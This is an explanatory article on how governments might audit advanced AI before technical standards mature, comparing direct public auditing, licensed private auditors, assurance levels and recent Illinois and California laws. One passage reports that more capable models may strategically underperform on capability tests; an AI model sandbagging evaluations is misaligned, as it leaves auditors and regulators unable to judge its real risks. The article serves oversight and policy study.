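# Government auditing of AI systems before technical standards are mature

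## What an audit needs, and what is missing for AI

An audit is a structured check of an organisation or a product by someone who gathers evidence and judges it. Accountants audit company accounts, aviation authorities inspect aircraft designs, and laboratories test children's toys before they reach the shops. Governments are now deciding how to audit artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the general-purpose models that a small number of companies develop. AI audits cover how a company manages risk, how well it guards its systems, and the model itself, including tests of what the model can do.

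*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a stricter, formal definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under it, an auditor collects and assesses information to determine "the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled". Somebody therefore has to specify the requirements first, and for AI models that work is far from done. Where no consensus standard exists, an audit may turn into an analysis that weighs many factors, according to *Independent Evaluations* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Readers then need to know its scope and method to understand the result. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can audit an AI system for fairness until the parties share a definition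 of fairness.

### Who audits, and what they examine

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. If the audit uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model, the first step is to choose or write tasks that fit the purpose. The second is to run the model through them, which can take a lot of engineering. The third is to read the scores, decide whether to run further tests, and write the report. One organisation may do all of this, or several may share it. For example, a ministry could write the method, hire a laboratory to run the tests, and judge the results itself.

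There are four kinds of auditor. A company's own staff know the product best and can see everything, but they work for the management whose decisions they are checking. Auditors whom the company selects and pays can expand quickly to meet demand, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want to be selected again. Publicly appointed auditors are private firms or academic groups that a public body chooses, so their next contract depends on the quality of their work, though public tendering makes the arrangement less flexible. A public body that does the audit itself can hold security clearances and a legal right to demand access, and it works under public scrutiny, but it cannot easily add staff and tends to build expertise only in fields the public worries about. Stein and colleagues present these as idealised types and note that, in practice, many publicly appointed auditors have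 conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting work.

Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit looks mostly at documents that set out who in the company is responsible for what, how the company identifies risks, and what it plans to do in an emergency. A security audit examines the digital and physical barriers that keep outsiders away from the company's models and data. A model audit examines the AI itself, through benchmarks, adversarial tests in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, or studies of how the model affects its users.

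Model audits depend heavily on how much the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. White-box access covers the whole model. The auditor can inspect its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its internal activity as it runs, and can fine-tune it (train it further). Auditors may also get documents, training data, source code or the results of the company's own tests, which the paper calls outside-the-box access.

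Black-box testing gives direct evidence about the system people will use, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum any audit needs. But auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their findings depend on which ones they choose. They also can't examine the model apart from the filters around it, so a model that lacks a dangerous ability may look the same as one whose filter blocks the answer. Fine-tuning can reveal such hidden abilities, but it requires deeper access to the model. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveys current practice and proposes a system of private auditors under public oversight.

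### The chain behind a trustworthy verdict

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets a requirement, a way of testing for it, or the competence a tester must have. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard for water pipes sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and describes how to test whether a sample does. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets such requirements. The maker can do this and issue a declaration, or an independent body can do it and issue a certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a given kind of check.

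A mature audit regime starts with a requirement that has a threshold for passing. It then needs a validated test method, meaning one that experts have shown to measure what it is supposed to measure. A competence standard specifies the skills, equipment and records that laboratories need to run the test, and an accreditor checks laboratories against that standard. These steps must come in order, because an accreditor cannot assess competence at a test that nobody has defined. Standards are mature when competent auditors working separately reach the same verdict and that verdict predicts safety in use. The first condition is much easier to meet than the second.

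### A radio transmitter

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates digital radio transmitters like those in Wi-Fi routers. It reserves certification, its more rigorous approval process, for the devices most likely to interfere with other radio users.

*Operation within the bands 902-928 MHz, 2400-2483.5 MHz...*, a section of the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, sets a power threshold of one watt and specifies how to measure it. A laboratory that measures average power must add up the power going to every antenna while the transmitter runs at its maximum power setting, so a manufacturer cannot pass by testing at half strength. The laboratory must leave out any time when the device is off or turned down. If the device has several modes of operation, the highest reading counts.

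The test method is also written down. eCFR's *Measurement standards* lists the published procedures that the FCC uses to determine compliance. eCFR's *Measurement facilities* requires the laboratory to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, with a scope that covers the measurements in question. The laboratory must record when it last calibrated its instruments. Its accreditor must meet ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, be recognized by the FCC, and reassess the laboratory at least every two years.

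Private certification bodies then issue the certificates. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies also retest samples of certified products and report to the FCC each year. They may not fill gaps in the rules. Under the parallel regulation for telephone equipment, which FindLaw reprints, a certification body may not certify equipment for which no requirements exist, or for which it is unclear how the requirements apply.

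Even this regime needs updating. In 2026, the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* revised the agency's procedures for checking products already on sale and created a faster review for certain applications tested in trusted laboratories.

### A language model

Now suppose that an auditor must decide whether a new language model would give serious help to someone mounting a cyberattack.

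The first problem is the threshold, because "serious help" has no unit of measurement. What counts as serious depends on whether the attacker is a novice or a professional, which targets they have in mind, and what other tools they already have. A threat model, which is a detailed account of who might attack, how, and with what effect, would settle these points. Brundage and colleagues found that companies and evaluators typically don't publish substantive threat models, and that standards for outside assessment were still at an early stage at the end of 2025. Auditors must therefore set their own threshold or use the company's.

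The auditor also needs a method. The auditor might assemble a hundred hacking exercises and count how many the model solves. But if the solutions to some of them were in the model's training data, the score partly reflects memory. The exercises may also be a poor measure of the model's ability to attack a defended network, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. If the auditor has human experts probe the model instead, the result depends on their skill.

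The rule requires the laboratory to test the transmitter at its maximum power setting, but a language model has no equivalent setting. A model that solves thirty of the hundred exercises might solve sixty with better instructions, extra software tools or some fine-tuning, and the auditor cannot know when the model has reached its limit. Brundage and colleagues add that more capable systems may become more likely to underperform strategically. A successful break-in to a test network therefore shows that the model is capable of one, but a failure shows only that this auditor did not get the model to succeed with the access and time available.

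There is also no established way to judge the competence of AI auditors or accredit them. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts drawn up case by case, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Two capable auditors may get different access, choose different tests and reach opposite verdicts without either having made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI. A laboratory could seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 now, but the scope of accreditation must name the measurements the laboratory is competent to make, and AI auditing has no agreed measurements. Companies also often update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them.

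For other parts of an AI audit, such as governance and security, auditors can borrow from established practice in other industries, as Stein and colleagues observe. Carnahan and Phelps warn that a standard covering only the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord does not establish that the pot is safe, because it leaves out the heating element. Similarly, a regulator who relied on governance and security audits alone would not establish whether a model might help attackers, because those audits leave out the model itself.

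### Missing standards and uncertain risks

Another difficulty is that nobody can say with confidence how large the danger is. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, advise US agencies to match the rigour of the checks, and the independence of whoever does them, to the risk, meaning how severe the consequences of a failure would be and how often they would probably occur. For a familiar product, an agency can estimate both from years of records. For a new and fast-changing one, it may face uncertainty, meaning that it can describe the bad outcomes but cannot reliably quantify them.

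Stein and colleagues define criticality as a combination of risk uncertainty, the possible harm to outsiders, the sensitivity of the information involved, and the time, skill and access needed to establish whether a developer's claim is true. Insurers' treatment of AI is a practical sign of its risk uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised.

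A regulator can have either problem without the other. Engineers may understand well how a new kind of transmitter interferes with nearby equipment before anyone has agreed on how to test it. An AI company can also hold a valid certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for information security management, while no one knows how likely a foreign intelligence service is to steal its model.

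The two problems often occur together, though, because each makes the other harder to solve. A committee cannot sensibly set a threshold without some idea of how much harm a given level of the measured quantity leads to, and estimates of harm improve slowly while every tester measures something different. Researchers' measures can also conflate the two problems. Stein and colleagues compare industries using a measure of risk uncertainty based partly on the share of standards still under development, so a missing standard counts as uncertainty almost by definition.

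A committee can produce a missing standard through drafting and trial runs, but reducing uncertainty about the danger takes incident records, experiments and time. If the committee writes the standard before anyone understands the danger, auditors may all agree and still be wrong about whether a system is safe.

### The question

Companies release new models whether or not the chain is complete, so someone has to judge them in the meantime, even if only by default. This raises two questions: who should do so while links are missing, and what should change once those links are in place. The second question concerns the handover, the transfer of some or all auditing work from a public body to private auditors or to certification against standards. If a regulator hands over too early, private auditors have to invent the requirements they are supposed to apply, but waiting too long may tie up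 scarce public experts in checks that others could do just as well.

There are four main views. The first is that a public body should audit AI systems itself until standards mature, then hand over the work that others can do safely. The second is that the state should now license and supervise private auditors, which US laws and bills call independent verification organisations. The third is that standards should come first, followed by conformity assessment against them. The fourth is that companies should be required to disclose their safety practices and test results, and government should check that the disclosures are true.

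## The view that government should audit directly

Some researchers think government should do much of the auditing itself, at least until standards mature. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in tests for critical risks, such as risks to national security, when the tests require grey-box or white-box access or involve sensitive information. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks to private auditors under public oversight.

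Four separate arguments support having government audit AI systems directly. They differ in how much of an audit they apply to and in whether they would still hold once good standards existed.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The FCC decided how much interference neighbours should put up with when it set the one-watt limit, so a laboratory that tests a radio transmitter against that limit does not have to. An auditor of a language model has no such limit to apply. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of an attack on a hospital's computer network. To approve the model's release, the auditor must decide that its benefits justify the added danger to hospitals and their patients, many of whom will never use it.

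The argument from accountability is that, without a written threshold, an audit verdict includes a decision about how much risk some people may impose on others, and that such decisions belong with an authority the public can hold to account through elections, legislatures and courts. A private auditor answers to its owners and clients, so on this argument a public body should give the verdict. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a related point about regulation in general, that democratic governments ought to have a say in how companies develop and deploy AI because it will probably transform society.

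This argument applies only to the final step of an audit, judging the evidence. A public body could pay a private laboratory to run the tests and still decide for itself whether the results were acceptable. The argument also assumes that the public body is accountable, which depends on whether outsiders can find out what it decided and why.

### Learning what a standard should say

People who write a standard need to know which tests work, which techniques bring out a model's hidden abilities, and which results have turned out to be misleading. They learn this largely by auditing models. If private auditors do that work, they may keep what they learn to themselves, since they sell their methods. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies that kept quiet about their research on climate change and financial auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal. A public body should therefore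 do enough auditing to learn what the standard ought to contain.

History offers some support for direct government auditing. In aviation, the life sciences and nuclear cybersecurity, among other fields, public bodies kept their access to information over many years and learned from it. They then wrote more standardised guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of their work. But Stein and colleagues, who describe this history, do not show that public auditing caused the standards to appear. They also found that in telecommunications and power-grid cybersecurity, companies shared what they knew and standards came faster, because better methods were good for profits. The argument from learning is therefore strongest for tests whose results could cost a company money, such as tests for dangerous abilities.

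A less drastic remedy would be to legally require developers and private auditors to give the public body their methods and results. But officials who have never tested a model may not understand what they receive, especially when success depends on skill at prompting or fine-tuning. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies have access to private auditors' information and also build their own expertise by carrying out audits.

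### Classified knowledge and dangerous results

An auditor needs to know how foreign intelligence services operate to judge whether a developer could stop one from stealing its model. Much of that knowledge is secret. Schuett and colleagues observe that national security experts know a great deal about sophisticated attackers, including states, that many people in industry have never faced. Their point is about model theft, but it applies equally to testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, if the test draws on classified knowledge of how weapons work.

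The results can be as sensitive as the knowledge that went into the test. A report on how testers got a model to plan a cyberattack might serve as instructions for an attacker. Leaks can also ruin the test. If the questions and answers end up in a later model's training data, the testers have to write a new one.

According to the argument from secrecy, the people who run such tests need security clearances, secure premises and legal duties of confidentiality. Public bodies can provide all of these, but so can some private firms and universities if the state clears their staff and controls their work. The argument therefore supports state control over who sees the material, but doesn't show that every tester must be a civil servant.

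### Harm to outsiders

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction, such as pollution, an externality. The harm from an AI-assisted attack would also be one, and Schuett and colleagues note that it might exceed what the developer could pay in compensation. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to look for dangers that could do more damage than that.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) models a similar decision, in which a company considers whether to study its own operations for problems. Without outside pressure, the company does the study only if the payoff it expects from acting on the findings, *E(M)*, is larger than the cost of the study, *C*. If the study has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million and otherwise reveals nothing useful, *E(M)* is $100,000, and the company will pay up to that amount for the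 study.

If there is also a 10% chance that the study uncovers a problem that hurts only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million fixing it, *E(M)* becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000. The company would then rather not do the study, even if it were free. An AI developer is in much the same position when considering an extra round of tests that might delay a profitable release.

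A regulator can give companies a reason to investigate by penalising those that don't. If the study costs $50,000, the company expects to lose $150,000 by doing it, so the expected penalty for skipping it must be higher than that. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $1.5 million. The penalty also works only if the regulator has the expertise to tell a thorough investigation from a superficial one.

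The problem remains if the company chooses and pays an outside auditor. Coglianese and Lazer expect such auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites a commenter who thinks market incentives probably favour lax audits. On this argument, neither the company nor its paid auditor has enough reason to examine the system thoroughly, so someone independent of both should do so, such as a public body or a publicly appointed auditor.

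### Starting with principles

These arguments don't settle how a public body can audit against requirements that nobody has yet written in detail. Schuett and colleagues propose that lawmakers begin with broad principles, that regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and that the requirements become more specific as practice matures. Under a principle such as "drive at a reasonable speed", drivers must work out what speed is reasonable and someone else must judge whether they complied, whereas a rule such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour fixes the required behaviour in advance.

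For AI, the principle might be that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. Before deploying a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would have powers to obtain information and correct inadequate practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. These requirements and powers would apply only to the companies that build the most advanced systems.

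The proposal assumes that judging a company's safety practices is easier than prescribing them. An official may be able to see that a safety case ignores an obvious way to misuse the model without knowing how to write a better one. Schuett and colleagues also assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety measures. Both are reasons to avoid detailed rules. They further assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, which is a reason for close supervision.

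Some requirements can be specific from the start. Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. They concluded that rules on what developers must report could already be quite detailed, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know. They wanted requirements for testing models to stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards, because testing was still "more art than science". Security requirements fell in between.

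They want independent third parties, as well as government, to test models for dangerous abilities and verify developers' claims, while regulators urgently build up the expertise to judge safety cases without outside help. They also think a developer's own staff are better than outsiders at bringing out a model's abilities, because the staff know which techniques work on that model. If they are right, a public body that tested alone would sometimes clear a dangerous model because its testers had missed what the model could do. Stein and colleagues suggest joint teams of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior company staff. That would help, but it would also give the company some influence over the test of its own product.

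The proposal suits an industry with a few rich companies, because they can cope with uncertain requirements. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if policymakers could already specify adequate safety measures, if people outside the AI companies could innovate on safety just as well as those inside, and if legal certainty were a central aim.

Regulation can also move from rules to principles. US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But unlike AI regulators, they initially knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the military had developed it first.

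### When nobody can specify the right action or the outcome

Coglianese and Lazer had earlier studied the same problem in other industries, and they distinguish three ways to regulate. Government can prescribe an action, such as installing a particular filter, which works well if companies are similar and their technology is stable. It can prescribe an outcome, such as a maximum level of emissions, if it can measure that outcome at reasonable cost. Neither works well when companies differ or change quickly and the outcome is hard to measure. Government can then require each company to analyse its own risks and make a plan to control them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

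Food safety is one of their examples. US meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which could not detect microbes. Laboratory tests could, but perishable food sometimes had to leave the plant before the results came back. The government therefore required each processor to identify the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where it could control them, set a limit for each point, and keep records showing that it stayed within the limits. Inspectors could examine the processor's plan and records and take their own samples.

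Advanced AI seems to fit the same description. Developers' methods change quickly, and nobody can measure the harm a model will do before people use it. But Coglianese and Lazer's working paper *Management-Based Regulation* (2001) says that management-based regulation shifts discretion over policy from the regulator to the company. Under direct public auditing, the public body still decides whether the result is good enough.

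The two approaches differ less when the criteria are vague. Coglianese and Lazer advise that a regulator may do better to get involved early if it can't say in advance what makes a plan acceptable, for example by approving plans before companies carry them out. Canada did this with fish processors, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which had fewer resources for the number of sites it oversaw, checked plans only when its inspectors visited. Prior approval should be more manageable for advanced AI, because there are far fewer developers than fish processors.

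American meat inspection also shows how the approach can fail. Government inspectors were continuously present at the plants, but they had the expertise to judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. According to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors that Coglianese and Lazer cite, officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. A regulator whose staff work in an AI company's offices could have the same problem if they couldn't tell a sound safety case from a weak one.

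### The objection from the rule of law

Under the rule of law, people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them, and officials should treat like cases alike. An official who judges AI models without a standard threatens both. Suppose two companies submit models with similar test results, and the official approves one and blocks the other. Without a threshold, the second company cannot easily show that the decision was wrong. The official might have judged honestly, or might have been punishing the company for criticising the government.

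Supporters of flexible regulation recognise the danger. Schuett and colleagues list bias and arbitrariness among the possible drawbacks of regulating by principle. Coglianese and Lazer write that vague criteria can also help companies, because inspectors who have grown too close to a company can interpret every ambiguity in its favour. In the meat plants, inspectors did not consistently record repeated violations, partly because their department had never set uniform criteria for identifying them.

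Some critics conclude that government should not require outside audits until standards exist. NTIA records one such comment about AI in employment, in which the commenter saw no mature and accepted standards for measuring bias. But if nobody audits a model in the meantime, the developer decides whether it is safe enough, also without a standard, and outsiders usually cannot challenge that decision.

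The better reply is to constrain the official's judgement with procedure. Before any audit, the public body would publish the questions it will ask and the kinds of evidence it expects. It would show the company its provisional findings and let the company respond. It would then give written reasons for its decision, which later applicants could cite if the body treated them differently. The company could appeal to a tribunal independent of the auditors. Time limits would prevent officials from blocking a model by never reaching a decision.

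In food regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration partly solved this problem by combining general binding rules with detailed guidance that companies could ignore if they showed scientifically that their own measures were just as effective. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to treat such guidance as compulsory and so lose the flexibility it was meant to preserve.

Procedural safeguards have limits, however. A tribunal can check whether officials considered the evidence and treated similar companies similarly, but it knows no better than they do how much risk is too much. A time limit also needs a rule for what happens when it expires. If the company may then release its model, an understaffed agency will approve models by default, but if the company must keep waiting, delay can still block the release.

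Officials cannot publish full reasons for a verdict that rests on classified tests. They could give the company a confidential version and let judges with security clearances hear appeals, but the public still could not compare decisions. The argument from secrecy therefore weakens the argument from accountability where the danger may be greatest.

On balance, procedure lets people challenge an official's decisions but does not make those decisions predictable. They become predictable only as published decisions accumulate and the public body turns them into guidance and then into rules. Until then, the objection is a good reason to limit what an official can do on judgement alone. An official needs less justification to require further tests or a short delay, for example, than to impose a permanent ban.

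### Which arguments survive mature standards

The argument from accountability largely stops applying to a risk once a mature standard covers it. When an accountable authority has set the threshold and the test, the auditor's job is closer to that of a laboratory testing a radio transmitter. Whoever writes the standard then makes the political choice. Schuett and colleagues caution that industry may dominate standards bodies, and they would leave more of the work to the regulator if it does.

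Most of the argument from learning also stops applying, because the standard records what auditors needed to find out. The argument applies again whenever models gain abilities that the standard doesn't cover. A public body that had stopped auditing altogether might be slow to notice this, and would have fewer people able to revise the standard.

The argument from secrecy would still apply once technical standards mature. A reliable test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would be just as sensitive after experts had agreed on it, and the standard itself might have to stay secret. The government could give such tests to cleared contractors, but not to an open market of auditors.

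Even with a standard, a company bears only part of any harm its AI system causes, and an auditor it pays still wants its business. But a good standard does make leniency easier to catch, because a second laboratory can repeat the test and compare the results. Stein and colleagues would accept auditors chosen by the company only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standardised. A standard meets only the second condition, so a regulator that let companies choose their auditors as soon as one appeared could still be acting too early.

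## The view that licensed private auditors should do it

Supporters of private auditing agree that AI lacks mature standards, but they think government is poorly placed to develop them. Legislatures and agencies move slowly, and they struggle to hire people who understand the most advanced models. Private firms could pay for that talent and try rival methods at the same time. The state would then license and supervise the auditors instead of examining every model itself.

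### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the fullest version of this idea. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a system would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark start from two problems. Lawmakers can state a goal, such as keeping AI from discriminating in hiring, but can't quickly turn it into technical requirements. Industry standards bodies can write technical requirements, but their engineers then settle questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination, without answering to voters. Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the outcome it wants and that licensed private regulators compete to find ways of achieving it.

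For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, while another might insist on tests before each software update. Every carmaker would have to hire a regulator but could choose which one and switch later. Unlike an ordinary auditor, the regulator could write rules for its clients and, with the state's permission, collect fines. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could revoke the regulator's licence if there were too many.

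In principle, private regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on leniency, because any that missed the government's target would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect investors to fund new ways of checking AI, much as they now fund AI itself, and some engineers to leave AI developers to start such firms. They doubt that public agencies could innovate in the same way even if they recruited top engineers, but offer little support for this claim. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer might satisfy several governments through one firm even if their goals differed.

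Hadfield and Clark also think supervision could become easier, because a government might watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. That advantage disappears for the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some of them. They also warn that regulators might help their clients cheat to win business, and that government would still need its own experts to detect this.

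The outcome can also be hard to measure, since a government can't wait to count biological attacks the way it counts car crashes. In Hadfield and Clark's example of this case, the government would announce a date by which every developer of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, must hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff try to provoke dangerous behaviour. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its work justified "high confidence" that terrorists could not use the model to help them make certain toxins. A group of experts would decide what "high confidence" meant, at first largely by judgement and later perhaps with specific metrics.

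In this example, officials would judge whether a red-teaming company can tell if a model is safe, instead of judging the model themselves. That takes much of the same knowledge, so the missing standard would still be a problem. Officials might plant a known weakness in a test model and see which companies found it. That would help them compare companies, but it would not show whether any company could find a weakness the officials hadn't thought of.

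### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a narrower job for private auditors. They would verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices, with access to confidential information. Its many authors include staff of organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain work from the proposal.

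Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. The company may use a more dangerous version internally, or give the audited model a new tool a week after the audit. It may also protect its public service well while storing its model weights carelessly.

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates for the levels not yet in use assume prompt investment.

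| Level | Length | Access to models | Access to the company | Cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mainly black-box, with several versions and with safety filters on or off | Selected documents, interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 | In early use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | Safety cases, decision records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
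| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, with tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Full access for several independent teams, including short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer says it tested a new model's hacking skills and found them below its own danger limit. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for a few weeks. They may find an obvious ability that the developer missed, but they take the developer's word for most other things.

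At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests, check that the model on sale is the one they examined, and ask staff how the company really decided to release it. This can expose careless work or cherry-picked results, but it would not reveal a stronger model the company had trained in secret.

Auditors at AAL-3 would probably find that model, because they track how the company uses its computing power and can look into anything that concerns them. They work with the company for years, and someone other than the company has to pay them. The main remaining worry is elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment.

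At AAL-4, auditors assume the company is trying to deceive them. They check hardware for tampering, inspect sites at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses for this level such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, and think government would probably have to take part.

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Neither level would reliably catch a company determined to commit fraud.

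The levels describe how sure the auditors are of their conclusions, so auditors could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They could also confirm that a model fell below the developer's danger limit without showing that the limit was sensible. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards for auditors to apply, and don't recommend a particular way to supply them.

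### An auditor of auditors

Developers can shop for a favourable opinion if the rules for auditors are too loose, but rigid rules leave auditors following checklists that become outdated as the models change. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose lasting goals and adaptable methods, under a non-profit overseer modelled on the body that supervises US financial auditors. Government would approve the overseer's standards. The overseer would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation if they broke the rules. As a private body, it could pay higher salaries than government does. To limit capture by the AI and auditing industries, its board would include many people from outside both.

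The overseer could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to support research on whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That research would test the first condition for a mature standard, that competent auditors agree. However, they would not require auditors to reveal enough for others to reproduce techniques unique to one firm, and a common standard may need those techniques.

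The overseer would need new laws, which could take years. Until then, the authors hope that customers, investors and insurers will press companies to accept good audits. Legislators have instead begun to require or organise audits before such an overseer exists.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute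 to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, describe the audit's methods and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the bill does not specifically require the auditor to test a model. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one,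 and even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where it means rules on how auditors plan their work, gather evidence and stay independent. Auditors of AI companies could follow similar rules. But financial auditors also have accounting principles for how a company should present its accounts, and AI safety has no agreed equivalent. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, calls assessing AI "an open technical and policy challenge" and finds little agreement about the key risks.

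It is also unclear who could do the work. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the Act sets up no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. The large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their audit methods. Specialist AI laboratories have the expertise, but they mostly test models rather than certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers, which might disqualify them if money is involved.

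Illinois partly works around the lack of a safety standard by having auditors measure each developer against its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and protects its model weights, but the Act does not set how strict it must be. If a developer promises to delay any model that solves more than 60 of 100 hacking exercises, the auditor can check whether the developer ran the exercises and kept its promise, but has no benchmark in the Act for deciding whether 60 is too high. Developers also have a reason to promise little, because the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

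In *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper also notes that the Act does not define the "internal controls" that auditors must assess and gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted report. Officials who wanted to compare auditors' methods might therefore find the most useful pages redacted.

### California approves auditors but requires no audits

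California's SB 813 provides for state approval of auditors but expressly does not require developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, along with AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and set procedures for suspending them or ending their designation.

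The bill had once gone much further. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom, the non-profit behind the bill, wanted companies that met safety standards to get some legal immunity in return for voluntary certification. As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two tiers, a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. Industry groups objected to the commission.

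The final law contains neither the immunity nor the commission. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups, which will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a state-identified standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

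Hadfield and Clark's market depends on government setting outcomes and making companies buy the service. SB 813 does neither, so California may end up with approved auditors who have few customers and no common outcomes to audit against. The law does require each IVO to send the state an annual summary of its standards and methods, which could help officials compare them. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, presents its voluntary design as flexibility.

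AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence, transparency and integrity, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on supervision under a 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

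### Proposals for a national system

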